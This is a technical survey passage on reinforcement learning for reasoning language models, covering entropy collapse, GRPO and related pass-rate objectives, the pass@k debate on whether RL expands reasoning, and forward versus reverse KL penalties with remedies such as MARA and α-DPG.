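Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, made the covariance view prominent. They trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. Without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, entropy dropped sharply and then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A simple curve fitted the relation between validation performance $R$ and entropy:

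$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

They conclude that models gain performance by losing entropy, and that performance has a predictable ceiling of $b - a$, which a model reaches when its entropy reaches zero. They also report that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training and matched the measured changes in entropy.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) recorded both covariances while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in five configurations, and found that each was only weakly correlated with the actual change in entropy. They suggest this is because the derivations assume plain gradient steps while the training used AdamW, but they did not test this by switching optimizers.

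Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, had more success predicting a narrower quantity: how an update on one sampled token changes the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position. Their formula has two parts. The first lowers entropy if the reinforced token's probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and raises it otherwise. The second depends on the whole distribution and always raises entropy when the advantage is positive. In the first example of this section, the answers at 50% and 49% both exceed the threshold of 47.6%. Reinforcing the first lowers entropy, but reinforcing the second raises it slightly because the second part of the formula outweighs the first. The prediction closely tracked measured local changes during training. Entropy at one position may be easier to predict than the average that Jin and colleagues followed, which also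 reflects every other update to the shared weights.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether entropy has to fall for performance to improve. They added an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below its level before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept improving and passed that of the model trained without the bonus. The curve that Cui and colleagues fitted therefore describes training without such intervention, and its ceiling does not apply to a model trained with one.

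## Measuring success by pass rate, log pass rate or pass@k

The examples so far followed one prompt at a time, but training covers thousands, and an objective has to combine the results into one number. When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the result on a prompt is its pass rate $p$. Developers can average $p$, its logarithm, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. These measures rank two models the same way on any single prompt, but their averages over several prompts can rank the models differently.

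### One family of objectives

Davis and Recht write the whole family as

$$J_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p(x))\big]$$

where $h$ is an increasing function and the average runs over prompts. The gradient for one prompt is $h'(p)\,\nabla p$, so $h'(p)$ is the weight on that prompt's $\nabla p$. The algorithms they study share a routine: sample several answers, give each one an advantage, and raise or lower its log-probability in proportion. Designers usually choose the advantages to reduce noise. Davis and Recht show that this choice also determines $h$.

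For GRPO, let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient of the pass rate is $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla \log \pi(y)]$. Because probabilities sum to one, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = 0$, so subtracting the constant $p$ from $R$ makes no difference:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - p)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a very large group these approach $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected update becomes

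$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

The derivation leaves out the KL penalty and clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. It also leaves out a small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. A larger constant brings $h$ closer to $p$.

Rejection sampling trains only on the correct answers. Its expected update is the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over those answers, which equals $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of the log pass rate $\ln p$. With a fixed number of samples, the expected update only approximates this gradient, since some batches contain no correct answer.

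| Procedure | $h(p)$ | Weight $h'(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | $1$ |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
| Rejection sampling | about $\ln p$ | about $1/p$ |
| Dividing by the variance | about $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds | about $1/(p(1-p))$ |
| Training on pass@k | $1-(1-p)^k$ | $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ |

The last row comes from *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025), which also derives the arcsine for GRPO and gives a method for turning any differentiable $h$ into advantages.

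A model that can solve every prompt maximizes all of these objectives at once, so Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies by task. They see no reason to prefer any $h$ to $p$ itself.

The choice of measure can change the optimum when raising the pass rate on some prompts lowers it on others. Suppose a model cannot distinguish prompts whose correct answer is A, which make up 60% of the total, from the rest, whose correct answer is B. If it answers A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its pass rates on the two kinds are $q$ and $1-q$. The average pass rate is highest at $q = 1$, where the model fails every B prompt, while the average of $\ln p$ is highest at $q = 0.6$. The averages of the arcsine and the log-odds increase toward $q = 1$, as the average pass rate does, because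 under both measures a gain on one kind of prompt comes with an equal loss on the other, and A prompts are more common.

The shared optimum also requires $h$ to keep increasing with $p$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider adding a bonus for uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, measured by the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome. A weak bonus leaves the optimum at $p = 1$. With the arcsine as the main term and a weight of 2 on the bonus, the pass rate that maximizes the objective is about 76%, even for a single prompt.

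### Whether GRPO favours hard prompts

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO give higher weights to questions that are too easy or too hard, and introduced the term "question-level difficulty bias" for this effect. It proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division and also changes how the loss treats length. Two months later, *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same name for the opposite claim, that GRPO gives very easy and very hard questions too little weight.

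Both accounts describe the same update:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla p \;=\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\nabla \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side weights the gradient of the pass rate, while the right side weights the gradient of the log-odds, which equals the average $\nabla \log \pi$ of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Li and colleagues start from this difference, so the factor multiplying it in their analysis is small when the pass rate is near 0 or 1.

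Giving each prompt a single parameter, its log-odds of passing, quantifies the disagreement. The gradient with respect to that parameter is the weight times $p(1-p)$, the rate at which the pass rate $p$ changes with the log-odds.

| Pass rate | GRPO: weight on $\nabla p$ | GRPO: push on log-odds | REINFORCE: weight | REINFORCE: push | $\ln p$: weight | $\ln p$: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
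| 0.01 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

GRPO gives the prompt at 1% five times the weight of the prompt at 50%, but only a fifth of the push. The bottom row shows another problem with saying that GRPO favours hard prompts, because a prompt that the model almost always solves gets the same weight and push as one that it almost never solves. The logarithm does favour hard prompts on both measures.

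The weight is the value, under the objective, of one more percentage point of pass rate on a prompt, so it fits the ranking reading of "incentivizes". The push fits the update reading, and it depends on the choice of parameter. If the parameter were $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the log-odds, GRPO would push every prompt equally hard.

The ratio between two algorithms' updates doesn't depend on the parameterization, because changing the parameter multiplies both updates by the same factor. Whichever column we use, GRPO's update is ten times REINFORCE's at pass rates of 1% and 99%, and twice REINFORCE's at 50%. So in any parameterization, GRPO shifts effort towards very low and very high pass rates relative to REINFORCE.

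Dr. GRPO, whose push is $p(1-p)$, pushes a prompt with a 50% pass rate about 25 times as hard as one with a 1% pass rate, compared with five times for GRPO. Dropping the division therefore makes the relative neglect of hard and easy questions worse, which counts against Li and colleagues' claim that Dr. GRPO mitigates this neglect without eliminating it. They propose removing the factor in front of the contrast altogether, which amounts to maximizing the log-odds. When they did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions it always answered correctly rose faster than under GRPO, and the share it always got wrong fell faster.

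*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the bias differently, as larger advantages for prompts whose groups are nearly unanimous. In a group of eight with one dissenting answer, only the dissenter's advantage is larger than it would be in an evenly split group. Its magnitude is 2.65, compared with 1 for every answer in an even split. The other seven advantages have a magnitude of 0.38 each, so the group's average is 0.66.

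The GRPO weights in the table assume very large groups, but developers commonly use groups of 8 or 16. At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain eight identical rewards and produce no update. Averaged over all groups, GRPO's weight on $\nabla p$ is 2.6, compared with 1.9 at a pass rate of 50%, so the five-to-one preference for the harder prompt shrinks to 1.4 to one. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that among groups that do produce an update, correct answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average, and dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this. At a pass rate of 1%, the advantage of a correct answer should be 9.9, but in a group of eight it cannot exceed 2.65.

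The practical effect of the division depends on how many prompts have pass rates near 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates estimated from 64 attempts each by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total push under GRPO and 13.9% without the division. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

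The simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own log-odds parameter. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average pass rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% without dividing by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick present this gap as an effect of the difficulty bias, though it may partly reflect larger steps. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles each group's nonzero update.

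### Log pass rate as a mixture of pass@k

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on right-or-wrong rewards should maximize $\ln p$, by analogy with supervised learning, which maximizes the log-probability of the right answer. Its starting point is a standard series:

$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ answers all fail, the gradient of $\ln p$ is the sum of the gradients of pass@$k$ over $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, each multiplied by $1/k$. The first term is the gradient of the ordinary pass rate. In this sense, standard reinforcement learning optimizes a first-order approximation to $\ln p$, which is $p - 1$.

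The proposed method, MaxRL, keeps the first $T$ terms. The weight on $\nabla p$ is then

$$1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{T-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

which is 1 when $T = 1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows. A simple estimator achieves this without computing any pass@k. REINFORCE adds up $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over the correct answers and divides by the number of samples $N$, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers. A correct answer thus counts for $N/(1+S)$ times as much as in REINFORCE, where $S$ is the number of other correct answers in the batch. The average of $N/(1+S)$ over batches is exactly the weight above with $T = N$. The practical version also subtracts the mean reward, skips batches with no correct answer, and has $T = N-1$. In code, the change from GRPO is to divide by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation.

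The number of samples is thus part of MaxRL's objective. More samples only make REINFORCE's estimate of a fixed gradient less noisy, but they also bring MaxRL's objective closer to $\ln p$. With 16 samples, MaxRL's weight is about 14 at a pass rate of 1% and 2 at 50%, compared with 3.7 and 1.9 for GRPO at the same group size. MaxRL's push on the log-odds is 0.14 at 1% and 0.50 at 50%. Exact $\ln p$ favors hard prompts on both measures, but MaxRL with 16 samples favors the 1% prompt by weight and the 50% prompt by push on the log-odds, so the prompts it favors again depend on the measure.

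The experiments begin with image classification, where ordinary supervised training maximizes $\ln p$ exactly. REINFORCE made little progress from a low initial pass rate, even with many samples per image, while MaxRL closely tracked supervised training once it had enough samples. The other tests compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a lower-noise version of REINFORCE:

- **Mazes.** A small transformer trained on a million distinct mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128 at every $k$ tested, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.
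- **Grade-school mathematics.** A 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over one dataset. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes and lost a great deal of pass@k. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them at about 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the starting model's for much of the run.
- **Competition mathematics.** Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, tested on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1, and in seven of the eight comparisons it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the starting model.

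RLOO optimizes the average pass rate directly, and no policy can have a higher average pass rate on the training prompts than the optimum of that objective. When MaxRL reaches a higher pass@1, the cause must be the path of training or how well the policy generalizes to new prompts. The experiments are good evidence that $h$ affects at least one of these, which Davis and Recht had left open. They support MaxRL better than the appeal to maximum likelihood does. Davis and Recht point out that $\ln p$ has no natural interpretation as a likelihood when a prompt has several correct answers, as a maze can.

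### How averaging can reverse a ranking

The same issue arises in evaluation, even without any training. Suppose Model A has pass rates of 0.9 and 0 on two prompts, and Model B has pass rates of 0.4 and 0.1 on the same two prompts.

| Average over the two prompts | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.450 | 0.250 | A |
| pass@2 | 0.495 | 0.415 | A |
| pass@3 | 0.500 | 0.528 | B |
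| pass@256 | 0.500 | 1.000 | B |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 1.25 | 1.01 | A |
| $\ln p$ | $-\infty$ | −1.61 | B |

Model A is better on the first prompt and Model B on the second, at every $k$. The averages differ because each measure weights the two gaps differently. Under pass@256, raising a pass rate from 0.4 to 0.9 barely changes the prompt's score, since 256 attempts nearly always include a success at either rate. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 takes the score from 0 to almost 1. For large $k$, average pass@k is close to the fraction of prompts whose pass rate exceeds a small threshold.

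That threshold keeps falling as $k$ grows. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so a model's pass rate is above zero on any prompt that has a correct answer within the length limit. With enough attempts, every model would solve every such prompt. An evaluator therefore has to choose a $k$ in order to call a problem within or beyond a model's reach.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reasoning

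Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base language models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

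Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. The trained model resembles Model A in the example above. A histogram of pass rates on Minerva supports this comparison. After training, more problems had pass rates near 100%, but more also had a pass rate of 0. Whether this change is an improvement depends on the choice of $k$, even though the histogram itself does not.

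In the same study, six training algorithms gave similar results. The gap between a trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 ranged only from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO. Switching between the plain pass rate and the arcsine made little difference in that test. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every $k$.

One objection is that a base model may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, especially given hundreds of attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. This changes which outputs count as successes but not the scale. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of reasoning several times, and compared Qwen2.5-32B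 with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, the trained model stayed ahead at every $k$ up to 1,024. The effect was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and they found no improvement on Minerva.

The reply weakens the original conclusion for the hardest mathematics, but much of the evidence still holds. Yue and colleagues had anticipated lucky guesses, so they read the base model's reasoning chains for some of the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for 5 of 6 problems from AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case. Their results on code show the same crossover, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues studied only mathematics and a limited number of trained models.

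Wen and colleagues also give a theorem about GRPO. If correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to end in a correct answer, then correct chains of reasoning have a positive advantage on average, and faulty chains a negative one. They infer that training makes correct chains more common. The statement about advantages holds for large groups, but a positive advantage does not guarantee that a chain becomes more common. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, A had a positive advantage and still lost probability after a step on the logits.

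*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the crossover to the way pass@k levels off as the pass rate rises. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated pass rate is 1/8. At that rate, pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1, so further training on the problem cannot raise it but can still narrow the range of solutions. The true pass rate may be lower than the estimate. If it is 1%, a group of eight still contains a correct answer about 8% of the time, but pass@256 is 92%, so further training could still raise it. In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes over the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

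Chen and colleagues then tracked individual problems. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When they restricted updates to problems with no success among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model improves on some problems. It is less clear whether those gains are new abilities. A model with a 0.1% pass rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

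*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems at the limit of what the base model can solve, where training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a rare correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds teacher guidance on problems near or beyond that limit, then applies reinforcement learning. It reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Because a teacher supplies some of the reasoning, this gain may have the same source as the gain from distillation.

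MaxRL used no teacher, and it improved on the base models at large $k$ with the same kind of right-or-wrong reward. This suggests that reinforcement learning on such rewards does not inevitably cause the declines Yue and colleagues measured. Those declines depend at least partly on which function of the pass rate the algorithm maximizes.

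## Forward and reverse KL divergence

Some researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. They argue that reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL, which is "mode-seeking", so the trained model settles on a few of the good answers, while forward KL, which is "mass-covering", would keep the others. But when KL serves as a penalty, the optimum in either direction keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as in the reference model. The direction matters more when a model cannot match its target distribution, or when training does not reach it.

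### A penalty or a measure of fit

For a policy $\pi$ and another distribution $Q$, reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, Q)$ and forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi)$. Reverse KL is large when the policy often gives answers that are rare under $Q$, and forward KL is large when the policy rarely gives answers that are common under $Q$.

KL has two different roles in training. As a penalty, which developers also use to guard against reward hacking, it compares the policy with the reference model, and training trades it off against reward. As a measure of fit, it compares the policy with a target distribution, and training minimizes it alone. The roles are easy to confuse because they coincide in the reverse direction. Let $R(y)$ be the reward, and define the Gibbs target

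$$G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting into the KL-penalized objective gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G)$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing reverse KL to $G$. The identity holds for every policy, so these are two ways of writing one objective.

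The forward direction has no such identity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) proves that, for general rewards, subtracting a forward KL penalty does not give the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. Fitting $G$ in forward KL is a third objective, with the same gradient as supervised training on answers sampled from $G$. A model that can represent any distribution reaches $G$ by fitting it in either direction, but reaches a different distribution when trained on the reward with a forward KL penalty.

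### The optimum under each penalty

Reverse KL to $G$ is zero only at $G$, so $G$ is the optimum under a reverse penalty.

With a forward penalty, the part of the objective that depends on the policy is $\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) + \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ln \pi(y)$. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to every probability must equal the same constant $\Lambda$, or else moving probability between answers would raise the objective. Therefore

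$$R(y) + \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \Lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

The constant must exceed the highest reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.70, a common correct answer with probability 0.27 and a rare correct answer with probability 0.03. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The reverse penalty multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ before rescaling, so its optimum is (0.240, 0.684, 0.076). Under the forward penalty, $\Lambda$ is about 1.211 and the optimum is (0.289, 0.640, 0.071).

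Both optima keep the two correct answers at a ratio of 9 to 1, because each formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Lowering $\beta$ does not change this ratio, but it makes the two optima differ more in their share of wrong answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, wrong answers have 0.01% of the probability under the reverse penalty and 6.8% under the forward penalty.

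Direction does affect the balance between good answers when their rewards differ. The next table lowers the common answer's reward to 0.9.

| $\beta$ | Penalty | Wrong (reward 0) | Common (reward 0.9) | Rare (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reverse | 27.4% | 63.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | Forward | 30.9% | 57.9% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | Reverse | 0.02% | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| 0.1 | Forward | 7.0% | 25.8% | 67.2% |
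| 0.01 | Reverse | about 0% | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| 0.01 | Forward | 0.7% | 2.7% | 96.6% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the two penalties favour different answers. GX-Chen and colleagues give the rule for the reverse penalty:

$$\ln\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The common and rare answers are equally likely when the two terms cancel, here at $\beta = 0.1/\ln 9 \approx 0.046$. Under the forward penalty, they are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.18$. The policy therefore starts to favor the better answer at a larger $\beta$ under the forward penalty, but keeps more probability on the other answer once $\beta$ is very small. Neither "mode-seeking" nor "mass-covering" summarizes this behavior well.

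GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with two groups of good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The rule predicted that the reverse-penalized policy would switch from favoring one group to favoring the other at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

### When the model cannot match its target

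Textbooks describe the two directions by fitting a target with a model too simple to match it. Suppose an answer has two letters, and the target is AA half the time and BB half the time. A model that chooses the letters independently cannot reproduce this. Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever gives AB or BA, so its best fits are "always AA" and "always BB". Forward KL is infinite if the model never gives AA or never gives BB. Its best fit chooses A or B with equal probability for each letter, so it gives both AA and BB but also gives AB or BA half the time.

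If the second letter can depend on the first, the model can match the target exactly, which minimizes the KL divergence in both directions. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a two-peaked target. A model restricted to a single bell curve shows the textbook behaviour, but a model with a separate probability for every option recovers both peaks with either direction of KL.

Language models choose each token based on all the earlier ones, so they are far more flexible than a model that picks letters independently, but they still have limits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites earlier proofs that even a simple checker can define a set of correct answers over which no standard language model can reproduce the reference model's proportions. It is an open question how much such limits matter in ordinary training.

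### The argument that reverse KL causes collapse

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, set out the argument most explicitly:

1. *Maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to a target proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$.* This is correct. It is the identity above with a uniform reference model.
2. *GRPO has no entropy bonus, which corresponds to $\alpha \to 0$, so its target is a single answer with the highest reward.* This is true only if one answer is best. If several answers tie, the limiting target spreads probability evenly over them, and with no bonus at all every split between them is optimal.
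3. *Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the policy collapses onto one answer.* This needs the further premise that the model cannot match its target.
4. *Forward KL is mass-covering, so it would prevent the collapse.* This fails if the target is a single answer, because a policy that always gives that answer also minimizes forward KL.

The argument therefore has a gap whether the best answer is unique or tied. If it is unique, the target has already collapsed onto it, so changing the direction of the KL divergence does not help. If several answers tie, the target is diverse, and the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why training misses it. Li and colleagues add that GRPO's KL penalty does not stop the policy from collapsing within the high-reward region. In the 9-to-1 example, however, the penalty does prevent this collapse for a flexible model at the optimum.

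*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) offers a version that avoids the problem with the target. It starts from the filtered model, which is the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the example, the filtered model is (0, 0.9, 0.1). It is the closest always-correct distribution to the reference model in reverse KL, and the Gibbs target approaches it as $\beta$ goes to zero. Kruszewski and colleagues consider this a good target and attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence that training minimizes when it fits a limited family of models to that target.

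Dymetman, a co-author of that work, adds that reverse KL from any ordinary language model to the filtered model is infinite, because the language model gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. Forward KL is finite, so the filtered model can itself be the training target. With reverse KL, the target has to be a Gibbs distribution with some positive $\beta$.

GX-Chen and colleagues accept the same formulas but attribute the problem to the target. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as collapse. Kruszewski and colleagues consider diversity preserved if a model keeps the reference model's proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If the reference model prefers one correct answer to another by 10,000 to 1, the filtered model keeps that ratio, which preserves diversity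 in Kruszewski and colleagues' sense but leaves the second answer too improbable for GX-Chen and colleagues to call the model multimodal.

### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum is narrow under typical settings, so even perfect training would produce a narrow policy. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another with the same reference probability. Only the ratio $R/\beta$ matters, so scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. When rewards are equal, no choice of $\beta$ raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to that of a common one.

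Their remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. Among the sampled answers whose reward reaches a threshold, it chooses the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$. It then gives every answer $y$ above the threshold the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\big(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The bonus cancels the reference model's preference, so the optimum gives all these answers the same probability. In the tied example with $\beta = 0.5$, the rare answer's reward rises from 1 to 2.10, and the optimum gives 14.9% to wrong answers and 42.5% to each correct one. The bonus has this effect only under the reverse penalty. With a forward penalty, the same rewards would give the rare answer 71% and the common one 12%. GX-Chen and colleagues also outline a variant that changes the reference probabilities as well as the rewards.

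In their simplest language-model test, they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for any valid answer. They trained with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. With the ordinary reward, all but one run collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often, and nearly all their answers were valid.

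This result supports the remedy, but it doesn't show that the target caused the collapse. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The base model answered 1 more often than 2, so any run that ended with only 2s cannot have reached the optimum. The runs that ended with only 1s fit the theory only if the base model hardly ever answered 2.

The other tests used rewards that vary between good answers, where the theory does predict a concentrated optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions against one reward model and scored it with another. MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse penalty and 1.60 with a forward penalty, while GRPO scored 1.32 and RLOO scored 1.28. The standard errors were about 0.1. MARA increased the variety of wording, but its semantic diversity was no higher than GRPO's.

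In drug discovery, MARA modified REINVENT's rewards. Over five runs on one task, the average number of distinct molecules with a reward above 0.8 rose from 6,569 to 6,834. On a second task, it rose from 5,433 to 5,635. But measures of broader structural diversity hardly changed.

### Changing the divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target and vary the divergence. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at $\alpha = 0$ to reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. It samples answers from the current policy $\pi$ and scores each one by

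$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1$$

where $p$ is the filtered model. The score is capped at 10 for stability, and the update then treats it like a reward. Computing $p(y)$ requires the reference model's pass rate on the prompt, which the method estimates from four sampled answers.

Suppose training has moved the earlier example to 10% wrong answers, 89% common correct answers and 1% rare correct answers. At $\alpha = 0$, a rare answer scores 9, a common one 0.01 and a wrong one −1, so the update strongly favours the correct answer that has become too rare. At $\alpha = 0.999$, the rare answer scores only 0.002 and the common one almost exactly zero. Wrong answers still score −1, so the update separates right from wrong but barely distinguishes the two correct answers. This is close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong reward.

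The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The training set had about 10,000 problems, and the test set had 200.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
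| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The comparison within α-DPG is the strongest evidence that the divergence matters. With the target, starting model and data held fixed, raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.999 lowered pass@256 by 7 points, or 14 of the 200 problems, and raised pass@1 by nearly 10 points. The greater diversity at the lower $\alpha$ therefore came with a lower pass@1.

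The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence because GRPO's objective doesn't include the reference model unless a KL penalty is added, so the two methods differ in target as well as divergence. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO brought its pass@256 to within three problems of the best α-DPG model. Training with the penalty also changed the base model in much the same way as training with $\alpha = 0.25$. Each made fewer problems easy than plain GRPO did, but each lost only three problems that the base model could solve.

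Li and colleagues propose Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) as an approximation to forward KL. For each prompt, DMPO samples a group of answers and builds a target distribution over them, in which each answer's share is proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$. The temperature $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in α-DPG. DMPO then computes the policy's shares over the same answers from each answer's average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

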